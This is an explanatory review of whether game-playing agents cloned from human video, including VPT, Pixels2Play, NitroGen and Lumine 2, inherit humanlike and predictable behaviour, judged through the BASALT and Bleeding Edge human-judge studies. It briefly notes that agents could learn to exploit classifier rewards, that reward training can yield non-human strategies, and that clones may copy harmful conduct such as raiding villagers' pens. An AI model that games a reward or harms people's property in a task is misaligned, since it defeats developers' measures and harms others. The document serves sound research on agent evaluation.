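# Whether agents pretrained on human video inherit humanlike and predictable dispositions

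## How agents learn to act from video, and what the question asks

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine to act by example. Developers train a model on recordings of people doing a task so that it learns to do what they did, instead of programming the behaviour by hand or having the machine find it by trial and error. The resulting agent may control a video game character, a car or a robot arm. The recordings are often ordinary video, because the internet has far more of it than any laboratory could film.

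Some researchers see a benefit in pretraining on human video beyond the skills it teaches. An agent that copies people may behave like them, and people are good at anticipating what other people will do. Drivers, colleagues or players who share a space with such an agent could then predict its actions much as they predict each other's. An agent that learns from scratch to maximize reward, a score that rises when it does well, is harder to predict because it may adopt any strategy that raises the score, even a strange one.

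The essay *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposes that a thousand volunteers wear cameras through their waking hours for five years, and that developers train a model on the footage to predict what each person does next. It argues that the model's values would be no worse than those of the people it copied, and that its intelligence would at first stay near the human level. The essay concedes that video leaves out inner thought, so a model could reproduce the behaviour through a process unlike human thinking and go wrong in situations unlike the recorded ones. It predicts that the footage will carry enough information about human thinking to keep that risk small, but offers no experimental evidence.

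The premise that people can anticipate other people has moderate experimental support. In *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, Thornton and Tamir (2021) asked participants how likely one action is to follow another, such as running after stretching. They compared these ratings with how often the transitions occurred in film scripts, time-use diaries, written instructions and annotated video. In the four studies that allowed averaging across participants, ratings and frequencies correlated at 0.34 to 0.38, roughly 40 to 55% of the highest correlation that noise in the data permitted. Individual participants' ratings correlated at only 0.13 to 0.20 on average. Participants saw bare pairs of actions, without the scene or the person, so people may well forecast better in everyday life.

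### From recordings to a policy

A policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. For a recording with observations o and actions a, training minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, considering everything seen so far. If the person turned left and the policy had given "left" a probability of 0.9, that moment adds 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. Training adjusts the network to make such expensive surprises rare.

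This loss favours policies that take each action as often as people do. If players at a certain fork go left seven times in ten, the policy with the lowest loss also goes left with probability 0.7. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* that, with unlimited demonstrations and a flexible enough network, the cloned policy becomes identical to the demonstrator's. A policy's human prior is the distribution over actions it has learned from human behaviour, before any reward training.

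Video is hard to learn from because it doesn't include the actions. A clip of someone playing a game shows the screen but not the key presses and mouse movements, so the formula above has no aₜ. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) worked around this for the game Minecraft with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action someone took from the frames before and after it. They paid people to play while software logged their inputs, trained the inverse dynamics model on those logs, used it to label a much larger set of web videos, and then ran ordinary behavioural cloning on the labelled videos.

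The trick works because it is easier to infer an action that has already happened than to predict the next one. Morin and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. If a walker who never bumps into walls has moved one square to the right, subtracting the old position from the new one shows that the action was "right". Predicting the walker's next move requires knowledge of the route. In their experiments, a very simple inverse dynamics model reached perfect accuracy once it had enough examples, while an equally simple cloned policy never did.

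The method has since spread beyond Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) describes a single inverse dynamics model that labels footage from many games, and *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) recovers clicks, drags and typing from screen recordings. The labels are still guesses, and according to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), their errors are concentrated at the edges of the data, where a learner most needs reliable supervision. This is a problem for studying dispositions because unusual human behavior also falls at those edges.

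### Reward training and the KL penalty

Cloning alone seldom produces an agent as good as its developers want. They often continue with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the pretrained policy acts, collects reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. This can pull the policy away from its human prior. To limit the pull, developers can add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the cloned one. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

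D(new ‖ reference) = Σ new(a) × ln[new(a) / reference(a)]

with the sum running over the possible actions.

Suppose people at some spot in a game walked round a neighbour's fence nine times in ten and broke through it once in ten. The reference policy therefore gives these choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The new policy's divergence from it at that spot depends on how often the new policy breaks the fence.

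| New policy breaks the fence | Divergence from the human prior |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 1.76 |

If breaking through the fence earns one point and walking round it earns nothing, an agent that maximises reward minus the divergence will break the fence 23% of the time. If the developers multiply the divergence by 0.2 before subtracting it, the figure rises to 94%. How much of the human habit survives therefore depends partly on a number the developers choose. The penalty for making a one-in-ten action common is also the same whether the action is vandalism or a harmless shortcut. Baker and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep their agent from forgetting skills it had not yet needed, not to keep it well behaved.

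### Where the recordings run out

A cloned policy learns only from situations that people reached, but once it acts for itself, its own actions affect what it sees next. For example, a cloned driver may drift slightly closer to the kerb than the people in its recordings did. The view ahead then differs a little from anything in training, so the next steering action is less reliable and the car drifts further. Researchers call the mismatch between training situations and the ones the agent meets distribution shift, and they call the way mistakes build on each other compounding error. The network still produces an action in unfamiliar situations, but the cloning loss does not constrain that action because no person demonstrated what to do there.

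An agent that errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers from its first error will be off course for about 5 steps of a 100-step task on average, and about 19 steps of a 200-step task. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of steps spent off course, so in the classic analysis the loss grows with the square of the number of steps.

That analysis is too pessimistic in some cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if training uses the logarithmic loss given above, the policy applies the same rule at every step, the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, and the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. When demonstrators vary, the squared growth can return unless the agent can recover from its mistakes. People vary, so this result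 does not automatically carry over to them. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with time even in a physically stable system, although demonstrations that cover enough situations avoid this. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's failed attempt can also leave it in a state from which the original plan cannot continue.

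*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a standard remedy called DAgger. Developers run the policy, ask the expert for the correct action in the states the policy reached, add the answers to the data and train again. This seems hard to apply to web video, because developers can't ask the person who uploaded a clip for the correct actions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes another approach, in which the imitator abstains when conditions have changed too much for its demonstrations to apply.

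Distribution shift affects whether people can predict what such agents will do. A person who wanders into an unfamiliar place will probably slow down, look around and turn back, and onlookers count on that. A clone in an unfamiliar situation may do the same if it happened to learn the habit in a general form, but low loss on the recordings is not enough to tell whether it did.

### Four claims inside one hope

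An agent has inherited a human disposition if it has a stable tendency to act as people would, including in situations absent from its training. In practice, the hope that agents will inherit such dispositions from video combines four claims: that their behaviour looks human, that observers can predict it, that it respects human norms, and that it comes from humanlike goals. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the rest.

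The easiest thing to check is whether behaviour looks human, by asking human judges or comparing statistics, but behaviour can look human without being humanlike in other ways. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of players described ambiguous figures to each other over 50 rounds. When the language model GPT-5 was instructed to write short, humanlike descriptions, its partners took it for a person 59% of the time, compared with 12% without the instruction and 84% for real people. Yet pairs of a person and GPT-5 picked the right figure less often than pairs of humans did. GPT-5 had learned from text, not video, but the same could be true of agents trained on video.

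Predictability is how accurately an observer can forecast what an agent will do. Legibility, a narrower notion from robotics, is how quickly an observer can infer a goal from the start of a movement. Humanlike behaviour can be hard to forecast, because people differ and err. In the gameplay recordings behind Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, no two paths through the same simple maze are identical, because players pause, take detours and correct small mistakes. A perfect copy of those players would be just as hard to predict. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, traces such differences in style to differences in beliefs, values and preferences. A policy cloned from thousands of players learns the whole mixture. Behaviour can also be predictable without being humanlike, as a thermostat's is.

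People commonly say in surveys that they want AI teammates to be predictable, but *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) found little empirical work beyond such surveys on how predictability affects a team's results or its members' preferences.

Norms can be descriptive (what people do) or injunctive (what people approve or disapprove of). Cloning targets descriptive norms, but one study suggests that imitation may miss something even there. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 encounters in which two people, one steering a pedestrian and the other a car, each tried to cross first without a collision. They compared good encounters with bad ones and extracted three principles, one of which is that the outcome should become apparent early. An agent built on these principles scored 43% higher with human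 partners than humans scored with each other. Yang and colleagues argue that demonstrations alone do not fully reveal such norms. Their result also implies that an agent can follow a norm better than people do, and in that respect be less like them.

The claim about goals is the hardest to test because different goals can produce the same behaviour. The post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a model good enough at imitating human decisions has probably reconstructed something like the planning that produced them. Planning requires a goal, and acting like a person does not show that the model has that person's goal. Even faithfully inherited dispositions would have drawbacks. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, said in a December 2025 talk that humanlike tendencies in AI systems could turn out well or badly, partly because no human has ever been in an AI's position.

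### What might undo the advantage

Critics' first objection is that agents pretrained on human video may not stay humanlike under reward training. The human prior describes a policy before fine-tuning, and every later update can move that policy towards behaviour that people never showed. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that optimising for reward can produce non-human strategies for interacting with people.

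Superhuman skill is a related worry, though a policy could in principle lose its human habits without surpassing people. An agent that outperforms everyone in its training recordings must sometimes do what none of them would have done, and asking what a person would do is then a poor way to predict its behavior. The lifelogging proposal qualifies its assurance about human-level intelligence with "at least initially".

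The remaining threat is that agents will successfully imitate harmful conduct in the data. People cheat, speed and wreck each other's work on camera. Baker and colleagues warned that, as their method spread to other domains, developers would have to deal with models "emulating inappropriate behavior". A strong KL penalty makes this worse in one respect, because it protects the whole human prior from reward training, including its bad habits.

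## The Minecraft agent trained on 70,000 hours of video, and its successors

In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks that they can dig up, carry and build with. In survival mode, they start with nothing and gather materials to make tools, which let them reach better materials. They also have to eat and fend off monsters. OpenAI chose the game for its Video PreTraining agent because the web has a lot of Minecraft footage and because players can do so many different things in the game. That freedom also makes the agent a good first test of inherited dispositions, since a game without a fixed goal lets players' habits show. The agent learned only by copying people until OpenAI trained it with rewards.

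### From contractors' key presses to a cloned policy

Baker and colleagues hired players through the freelancing site Upwork at $20 an hour and at first asked them only to play survival mode as they normally would. The team trained its inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of contractor play, including sessions spent gathering as much wood as possible. On recordings not used in training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and its estimates explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Policies cloned from its labels stopped improving at crafting once the inverse dynamics model had about 100 hours of training data, so roughly $2,000 of contractors' time would probably have been enough for most of the results.

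The team searched the web for videos with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and collected about 270,000 hours. Much of this was unsuitable because it showed the player's face in a corner, carried a channel's logo or came from another version of the game. Workers labelled 8,800 still images as suitable or unsuitable, and filtering the videos with a classifier trained on those labels left about 70,000 hours.

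The filtering also determined which people the agent would copy. Many of the search phrases target tutorials and first episodes. The team rejected any video whose title or description contained the word "multiplayer", and the classifier removed footage of creative mode, in which players build without gathering materials first. The remaining videos probably showed mostly people playing alone, often while teaching newcomers how the game works. Such footage contains very little about how players treat each other's houses and belongings, so the agent's behaviour is weak evidence about whether agents inherit social norms from video.

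The inverse dynamics model then labelled the 70,000 hours of video, and the team trained a policy with 0.5 billion weights to imitate the labelled actions. Training took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The policy takes the player's screen, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, as input and outputs key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second.

How closely a clone can match people depends partly on how it chooses its keys. In an example from Baker and colleagues, half of all players walk forward while attacking and the other half step left while dropping an item. If a policy decides on each of those four keys separately, the best it can do is press each one half the time, so it produces one of the two human combinations only once in eight attempts and otherwise does something no player did. The team largely avoided this by having the policy choose among 8,641 predefined combinations.

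The team deliberately left out one human habit, idling. Players press nothing and leave the mouse alone 35% of the time, perhaps because they are waiting for something to finish or have stepped away. Early models trained to imitate them often idled more than 95% of the time, so the team deleted the idle frames from the footage used to train its largest models. The change made the agent better at crafting, but an onlooker who expects it to hesitate where a person would will probably be wrong more often.

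### What the agent did unprompted

Baker and colleagues let the agent play 2,500 one-hour games without telling it what to do. It chopped down trees and turned the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, the workbench needed to make most later items. It swam, hunted animals and ate them, gathered berries and mushrooms, killed zombies, made dyes from flowers, and took rare items from village chests. It also learned pillar jumping, a common trick in which players climb by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under their feet.

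An agent would be very unlikely to discover these skills by chance. Even when facing a tree, it has to attack for 60 consecutive steps to get one log. If it pressed the attack key at random half the time, it would get a log about once in a billion billion tries.

The agent played Minecraft poorly, though. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors, who were proficient players, made 5.44. Someone watching for a minute might well have recognised what it was doing, but in an hour it completed far less of the usual sequence than people do.

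The agent also matched some players better than others. Throughout training, it improved at predicting the people in the web videos, but after seven passes through the data it began to get worse at predicting the contractors. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently, or that their version of the game looked different on screen. The smallest of three models, with 71 million weights, was the worst at predicting web players but the best at playing the game. How well a clone predicts human footage is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will do, even in the game it learned from.

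Further cloning on narrower footage helped a great deal. The team tried two datasets, one with about 3,000 hours of web video showing the first minutes of a new game and the other with about 420 hours of contractors trying to build a basic house in ten minutes.

| How much more the agent made or collected | After early-game video | After house-building play |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
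| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |

Training on the early-game video only strengthened skills the agent already had. After training on the house-building play, it began to make wooden tools and then stone ones, and it raided villages more often. OpenAI reports that it sometimes built a rudimentary shelter. Many contractors had spent their first two minutes making tools before they started on the house, and the agent seems to have learned this opening much better than the building that followed. It may even have overdone the opening. If the 213-fold increase applies to the earlier figure of 0.19, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times the contractors' ordinary rate.

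### Human habits, human controls and the game itself

Some of the agent's resemblance to people comes from its controls. It sees what a player sees, turns its view with a mouse and must craft by dragging items around a menu. Any agent with these controls will look around, walk up to things and fumble in menus somewhat like a person, whatever its goal. But the controls do not supply the skills. When Baker and colleagues gave the same controls to an untrained network and rewarded it for progress, the network never learned to collect logs reliably.

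The game's rules probably explain more. Nobody can make a crafting table without planks, or planks without logs, so every competent player goes through the same steps in the same order. One experiment shows how hard it is to separate the influence of the rules from human habit. Baker and colleagues trained a version of the agent to respond to sentences, using captions of players' spoken commentary from about 17,000 hours of video. Given the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds", it collected more seeds. But when it was told to make a wooden pickaxe and had the materials for a stone one, which is stronger, it often made the stone one. The team thinks the agent was following what players usually craft next. In that sense it had a human habit, which anyone who knows the game could have predicted. Making the better tool is also sensible play, so an agent that learned to play well without human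 data might do the same.

Things people do that the game does not call for would be better evidence. Picking flowers to make dyes is perhaps the best candidate on the list, because dyes do little to help a player survive. It would count as an inherited disposition only if the agent did it about as often as people do, and in similar circumstances. Taking items from village chests is a weaker candidate, because the game itself stocks those chests and any agent that wanted useful items would open them, though it may look like theft to an outsider.

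*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about their cards. Its clones learned from 1,700 to 18,300 recorded games. They picked up the conventions that human and AI players share, but on the patterns particular to people they differed from the human figures by tens of percentage points. Like people, they sometimes played a card they had received no hint about, but they did so in different situations. These clones learned from game records instead of video. Cloning also worked where examples were plentiful, so more data might close the gap. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a general resemblance to people extends to their rarer habits, which would best show an inherited disposition.

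An agent can learn to play games well without human footage. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes a model trained to imitate 150.3 hours of synthetic demonstrations. It succeeded 69.6% of the time on a benchmark that tests following instructions in a game. Game-TARS, a larger model whose roughly 22,000 hours of training data included human play, succeeded 64.5% of the time, although it did better on a test based on the shooter Doom. So an agent's success at a game is poor evidence that it has absorbed anything particular to people.

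### Pixels2Play

Baker and colleagues judged their agent mainly by what it collected and crafted. In a later competition, people judged how humanlike Minecraft agents seemed, but most builders of new agents still measure success at tasks. Pixels2Play, a model from the company Player2, is a partial exception because its makers set out to produce humanlike play. They want to use it for gaming companions and computer-controlled characters, and a companion that didn't play like a human would presumably not be much fun.

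Yue, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels to Play*, claim "recognizable human-like behavior" across a wide range of 3D games. They trained a model to imitate recorded play and, like the VPT team, added web video that an inverse dynamics model had labelled. In a mostly qualitative evaluation, they found that the model could play simple Roblox games and some old MS-DOS titles at about the level of a novice. *Learning to play* (2025), which describes a version that accepts written instructions, still lists measurement across many games as a remaining challenge.

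The next version had more data and more tests. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, released models with up to 1.2 billion weights, along with more than 8,300 hours of play with the players' inputs recorded. They also had people watch the agent play and take over when it got stuck, then trained it on what those people did. These corrections, a form of DAgger, made up less than 1% of the data.

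Their most relevant finding is that the 2026 version learned to hold a direction for several seconds or pause before acting when it could see its own past actions. Without that input, it tends to act continuously. Yue, Salia and colleagues call the holding and pausing more human-like and illustrate it with sample videos. Some of the smoothness comes simply from the team drawing the exact size of each mouse movement from a bell curve based on human recordings. The 2025 version hid past actions from the policy. Players hold keys down for a while, so a policy that can see its last key press may learn just to repeat it and ignore the screen. More data and a changed design allowed the 2026 version to use past actions.

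People compared gameplay from 2026 models of different sizes to judge how well each performed, not how human it seemed. The project's showcase of "real human like behaviour" is as ambiguous as the stone pickaxe example. The agent switches to its side-arm when its main weapon runs out of ammunition, which any player who wanted to keep fighting would do.

Another of the team's tests shows that cloning can copy people's movements without reliably copying their purpose. To open a door and leave a maze, the player has to press three red buttons. Many people in the recordings pressed them while already turning round, so the press hardly stood out as a separate action. Without instructions, the agent pressed all three buttons in only about 20% of trials. When the team told it to press the red buttons, it did so in about 80%, so it was usually able to press them. Someone who watched the agent move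 like a person without instructions, and assumed it had the same purpose, would usually have been wrong.

### NitroGen

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) recovered the missing actions another way. Some players, at first mainly speedrunners trying to finish games as fast as possible, show a picture of their controller in a corner of the video, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team, led from the chip company NVIDIA, collected 71,000 hours of such footage and trained a model to read the controller. The model identified button presses with 96% accuracy. *Cortex* (2026), a study of cloned play in the shooter Quake, notes that this is not an inverse dynamics model, because the labels come from the picture of the controller rather than from changes in the game.

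The final dataset contains 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games and 818 content creators. Training on the raw footage made the agent idle too much, as the VPT team had also found, so Magne and colleagues kept only segments in which the player was pressing something at least half the time. They also sought a range of games and skill levels, but their agent still learned from players who publish videos with a controller shown on screen.

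NitroGen takes a single frame as input and outputs the next 16 actions. The team found no benefit from giving it earlier frames as well. An agent built this way can copy quick reactions, but not behaviour that depends on what happened a minute ago, unless the screen still shows some trace of it. It would have difficulty bearing a grudge, returning a favour or growing cautious after a defeat.

The team tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten games, such as beating an enemy or reaching a place, and human evaluators judged whether it succeeded. The team also held one game out of pretraining, then trained the network on a limited amount of footage from that game. The pretrained network completed 10% more tasks on average than one trained from scratch in one set of comparisons, and up to 52% more in another. These figures measure task success and do not show whether NitroGen plays like a person.

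### General Intuition and the newest agents

General Intuition has access to much more footage than any of these projects. Its sister company Medal runs a service for sharing gameplay clips and pairs the video with data on what the player did. According to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, more than 17 million people use Medal each month and have shared billions of clips. Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* that General Intuition has started to make its models available. Its chief executive, Pim de Witte, says they can act in real time in environments they have never seen.

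The company and its backers often appeal to human likeness. The investor Vinod Khosla talks about teaching AI "human intuition", and de Witte told GamesBeat that players want opponents with "the same constraints as you", instead of bots that already know where everyone is hiding. De Witte's point is about the interface, because an agent that sees only the screen will be surprised and deceived in some of the ways people are, even if it has learned nothing from them. The GamesBeat interview includes no task success rates or measurements of human-likeness.

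The clips may not be representative of how people play, since players tend to upload their victories. De Witte dismissed this as a shallow criticism and said the company has other kinds of data too. Even a complete record would be limited, because people behave differently when nothing is at stake. De Witte says the company sees more accidents in simulation on any given day than happen across the United States, which he considers an advantage for training models on events that are hard to predict. The number of accidents probably also means that players take risks in games that they would never take in a real car, and a model that copied them faithfully would learn to drive the way people do when a crash has no real consequences.

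The newest agent appears far more capable than any of these. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and also completed the game's expansion, which it had never seen in training. Four years earlier, the VPT agent averaged less than one crafting table in five hours of play. Lumine 2 combines the last 24 seconds of play with a memory that reaches back several minutes, so it could in principle show habits that NitroGen cannot, because NitroGen receives only a single frame. But the main results reported for Lumine 2 are again which games it finished and how fast.

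This emphasis is common in the field. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that the most standardised tests are for playing games with well-defined tasks, and that validated models of how players behave are less established. Agents that can play for 20 hours make this gap easier to address. In a game as open as Cyberpunk 2077, a player makes many choices that the story does not dictate, such as whom to attack, what to take and when to wander off. Zou has released Lumine 2's weights and the gameplay data, so other researchers can now check whether the agent makes those choices as the players in its recordings did.

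## Whether people judge such agents humanlike: the BASALT competition

Counts of planks or finished quests measure an agent's skill, but to learn whether it seems human, researchers have to show its play to people. The organisers of a 2022 Minecraft competition called BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks) did this on a large scale. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, and their dataset paper *BEDD* (2023) covers the judges' answers in more detail.

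The organisers set four tasks that are easy to explain but have no reward function. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen up two animals of the same kind next to a village house, and build a new house in the style of the surrounding village. No simple program can tell whether a waterfall is beautiful, so people had to judge the results.

The two village tasks came with an explicit injunctive norm, "Don't harm the village". The organisers' examples of harm were taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. The contractors who recorded demonstrations for the contest worked under the same rule, so their recordings should show more consideration for villages than ordinary web footage does.

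### Teams and judges

Sixty-three teams took part. The organisers gave them OpenAI's VPT models and recordings of people doing the four tasks. The published dataset contains 361 hours of these recordings. All five entries that Milani and colleagues describe in detail used VPT. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most like its own situation, then repeated that person's actions for up to 128 steps, or about six seconds. The winning team, GoUp, used a version of VPT to walk around, trained image models to spot things like caves and animals, and wrote scripts for much of the rest, including fixed routines for building the pillars, walls and doors of houses. The organisers' baseline simply combined VPT with further cloning on the recordings.

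The organisers recruited 65 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and required them to pass a quiz on Minecraft. Judges watched two videos side by side, starting from the same point in the same world, and chose the better player or declared a draw. The 17 players were agents from 13 teams, the cloned baseline, an agent that acted at random, and two of the organisers as human experts. The organisers discarded 417 poor answers and kept 3,049 comparisons.

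They converted these comparisons into ratings with TrueSkill, which, like chess ratings, accounts for each opponent's strength. For each task, they then subtracted the average rating, so that a score of zero means average for this field of players, and divided by the standard deviation or by one, whichever was larger.

| Task | Second human expert | First human expert | GoUp | UniTeam | Cloned baseline | Random agent |
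|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

The cloned baseline scored closer to the random agent than to either human. GoUp, which had the best score in the contest, beat the baseline by the widest margins on the waterfall and the house. But it built the house with scripts, so its score is weak evidence for learning from human footage. VPT did help agents navigate the Minecraft world. Every entry that year could do this, and the entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently.

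### Seeming human and doing no harm

For every pair, the judges were also asked which player seemed more like a person and less like a bot. Milani and colleagues report that no machine-learning agent outperformed the human experts on this or any other question.

This result is hard to interpret because the humans were also far better at the tasks. Judges answered the question on the same page where they decided who had done the better job, and an agent that keeps failing may look like a machine for that reason alone. One judge complained that a player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". Another wrote that an idle player "went AFK" (away from keyboard), which gamers normally say about a person. The contractors' recordings also contain behaviour that a judge could easily have taken for a bot's. In one, the player finishes a waterfall and then stares at it for three minutes until time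 runs out. In another, the player makes stone tools instead of looking for a cave.

The question also doesn't specify which humans the judges should have in mind. Milani and colleagues ask whether a humanlike agent should resemble a novice or an expert. Both human players in the contest were experts, so judges might have rated an agent less humanlike than those players because it faithfully copied beginners.

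In the two village tasks, judges also marked whether each player had harmed the village. An agent can do well on this question because it lacks the skill to do much damage, so a good score doesn't show how it would behave if it were more skilled. Milani and colleagues advise researchers to check that the random agent scores poorly on every question except harm, where they expect it to do well. Its random key presses almost never yield even a single log, and stealing a villager's sheep would require getting into the pen and luring the animal out with the right food.

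Suppose two agents each play the pen task 100 times. The first never catches an animal and never harms the village. The second fills its pen 80 times, but in 8 of those games it takes the animals from a villager. The first agent has fewer harmful games, but we can't tell from its record what it would do if it could catch animals. The second agent left the villagers' animals alone in nine out of ten successful games, which is at least some evidence of restraint.

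A fairer comparison would count harm only in games where the agent had both the skill and the opportunity to cause it. The published data allow a rough version of this, because judges also recorded whether each pen held two animals of the same kind. A newer agent as capable as Lumine 2, which can finish a long commercial game, could probably rob a villager's pen if it were disposed to, so a low harm count would be much stronger evidence that it wasn't.

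### Passing for human in Bleeding Edge

Researchers at Microsoft reduced the problem of skill by choosing a simpler task and training agents until they were good at it. They worked with the studio Ninja Theory on its online combat game Bleeding Edge, which Microsoft had adopted as a test bed for agents that can play with people, according to Cambridge Network's *Microsoft Research Cambridge collaborates with game developer Ninja Theory*.

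In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) had human players and two agents steer a character from an island to one of 16 places on the main map. Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, without any human play to copy. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Sixty employees then watched pairs of clips and chose the one more likely to show a human. They picked the real person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one.

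When judges compared the two agents directly, they usually thought the hybrid agent was more human, even though judges had found it slightly easier to tell from a real person. It won 78% of these comparisons in one group of judges and 62% in the other. Devlin and colleagues suggest that a judge's verdict may depend partly on the other clips they have seen.

The team also tried to replace the judges with classifiers. The best of these agreed with the human majority on 85% of the pairs that included a person. When both were agents, the best classifier correctly predicted which one people would find more human only 53% of the time, close to chance. Devlin and colleagues recommend against using such classifiers as a reward, because agents could learn to exploit the classifiers' weaknesses.

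*How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports on an agent that judges did not reliably distinguish from a person. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how the researchers built an agent that passed as human. They watched clips of the earlier agents and saw them swing the camera wildly, bump into walls and sometimes move oddly slowly. They then retrained the hybrid agent with a small penalty for each of these faults, and gave it 14 possible actions instead of 8 so that it could turn more gradually. The new agent learned from reward alone and, like its predecessors, had no human demonstrations to copy.

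Each judge saw six pairs of clips and chose the clip in each pair where the player moved more like a human would in the real world. The median judge identified the person five times out of six against each of the older agents, but three times out of six against the new agent, the same as guessing. All the agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so differences in skill probably don't explain the result.

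The team counted a pass if the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%. This rule is easier to pass with few judges, because the interval is wider. But the new agent had 92 judges, and it also passed when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with random samples of 50.

The result shows that an agent can look human without having inherited human dispositions. This agent had no human prior, but three penalties and finer steering were enough to make its movement pass for a person's. Its designers supplied the human influence by deciding what looked wrong. The BASALT agents had learned from thousands of hours of human play and still did not seem more human than the human experts, although their tasks were much harder than the first agent's.

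### What judges look for

The judges' written explanations help show why such small changes worked. Milani, Juliani and colleagues sorted 395 of them by the features they mentioned. Smoothness of movement was the most common, making up about 40% of the features judges cited for the player they thought was human and about 49% for the other player. Judges also looked for signs that the player had a goal and was responding sensibly to its surroundings, for example by staying on a path or collecting useful items.

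The judges did not always agree on what these features meant. Less accurate judges were more likely to treat smooth movement as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. One judge thought bumping into a wall looked human, because people do it when they get "distracted and look away for a moment". Another objected that the character's jump would have badly hurt a real person. The question was about movement in the real world, but in a sample of explanations, 13 were clearly about either real-world movement or how people control a game character, and 11 of those were about controlling a character.

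Judges' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. Their median reported certainty was the same for the symbolic agent, which they usually recognized as artificial, as for the new agent, which they could not tell from a person. Judges with more video game experience were no more accurate, perhaps because everyone has watched people walk and run.

Researchers still rely on this kind of test. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) calls a game version of the Turing test the most common way to measure believability. In both *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) and *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), people again choose which of two clips looks more human.

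### Rating a clip and forecasting the next move

The judges in all these studies rated behaviour after it had happened, and none were asked to predict what the player would do next. Judging whether behaviour looks human and predicting it are different abilities. For example, a bot that walks into the same wall every time does not look human, but anyone who has seen it do so twice can predict it.

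The clips were often too short to reveal much about dispositions. In *Navigates Like Me*, the symbolic agent's clips lasted 8.3 seconds on average and the hybrid agent's 15.3 seconds. BASALT's recordings were longer, but judges took only about six minutes to assess two attempts at the house-building task, on which contractors spent six and a half minutes on average, so many judges probably skimmed. They also couldn't intervene to see how a player would react, for example by blocking its path.

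A test of predictability could reuse much of this set-up. Researchers would pause a video just before the player makes a choice and ask observers how likely each possible next event is. In the pen task, for example, they might pause when the agent is standing between a villager's full pen and a field of loose sheep, and ask how likely it is to take the villager's animals within the next 30 seconds. They could then score each forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to what happened, which is the same loss behavioural cloning uses.

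Agents are convenient to test this way because researchers can save the game and run them repeatedly from the same moment. If an agent takes the villager's animals in 30 of 100 runs, the best possible forecast is a 0.3 probability that it will take them.

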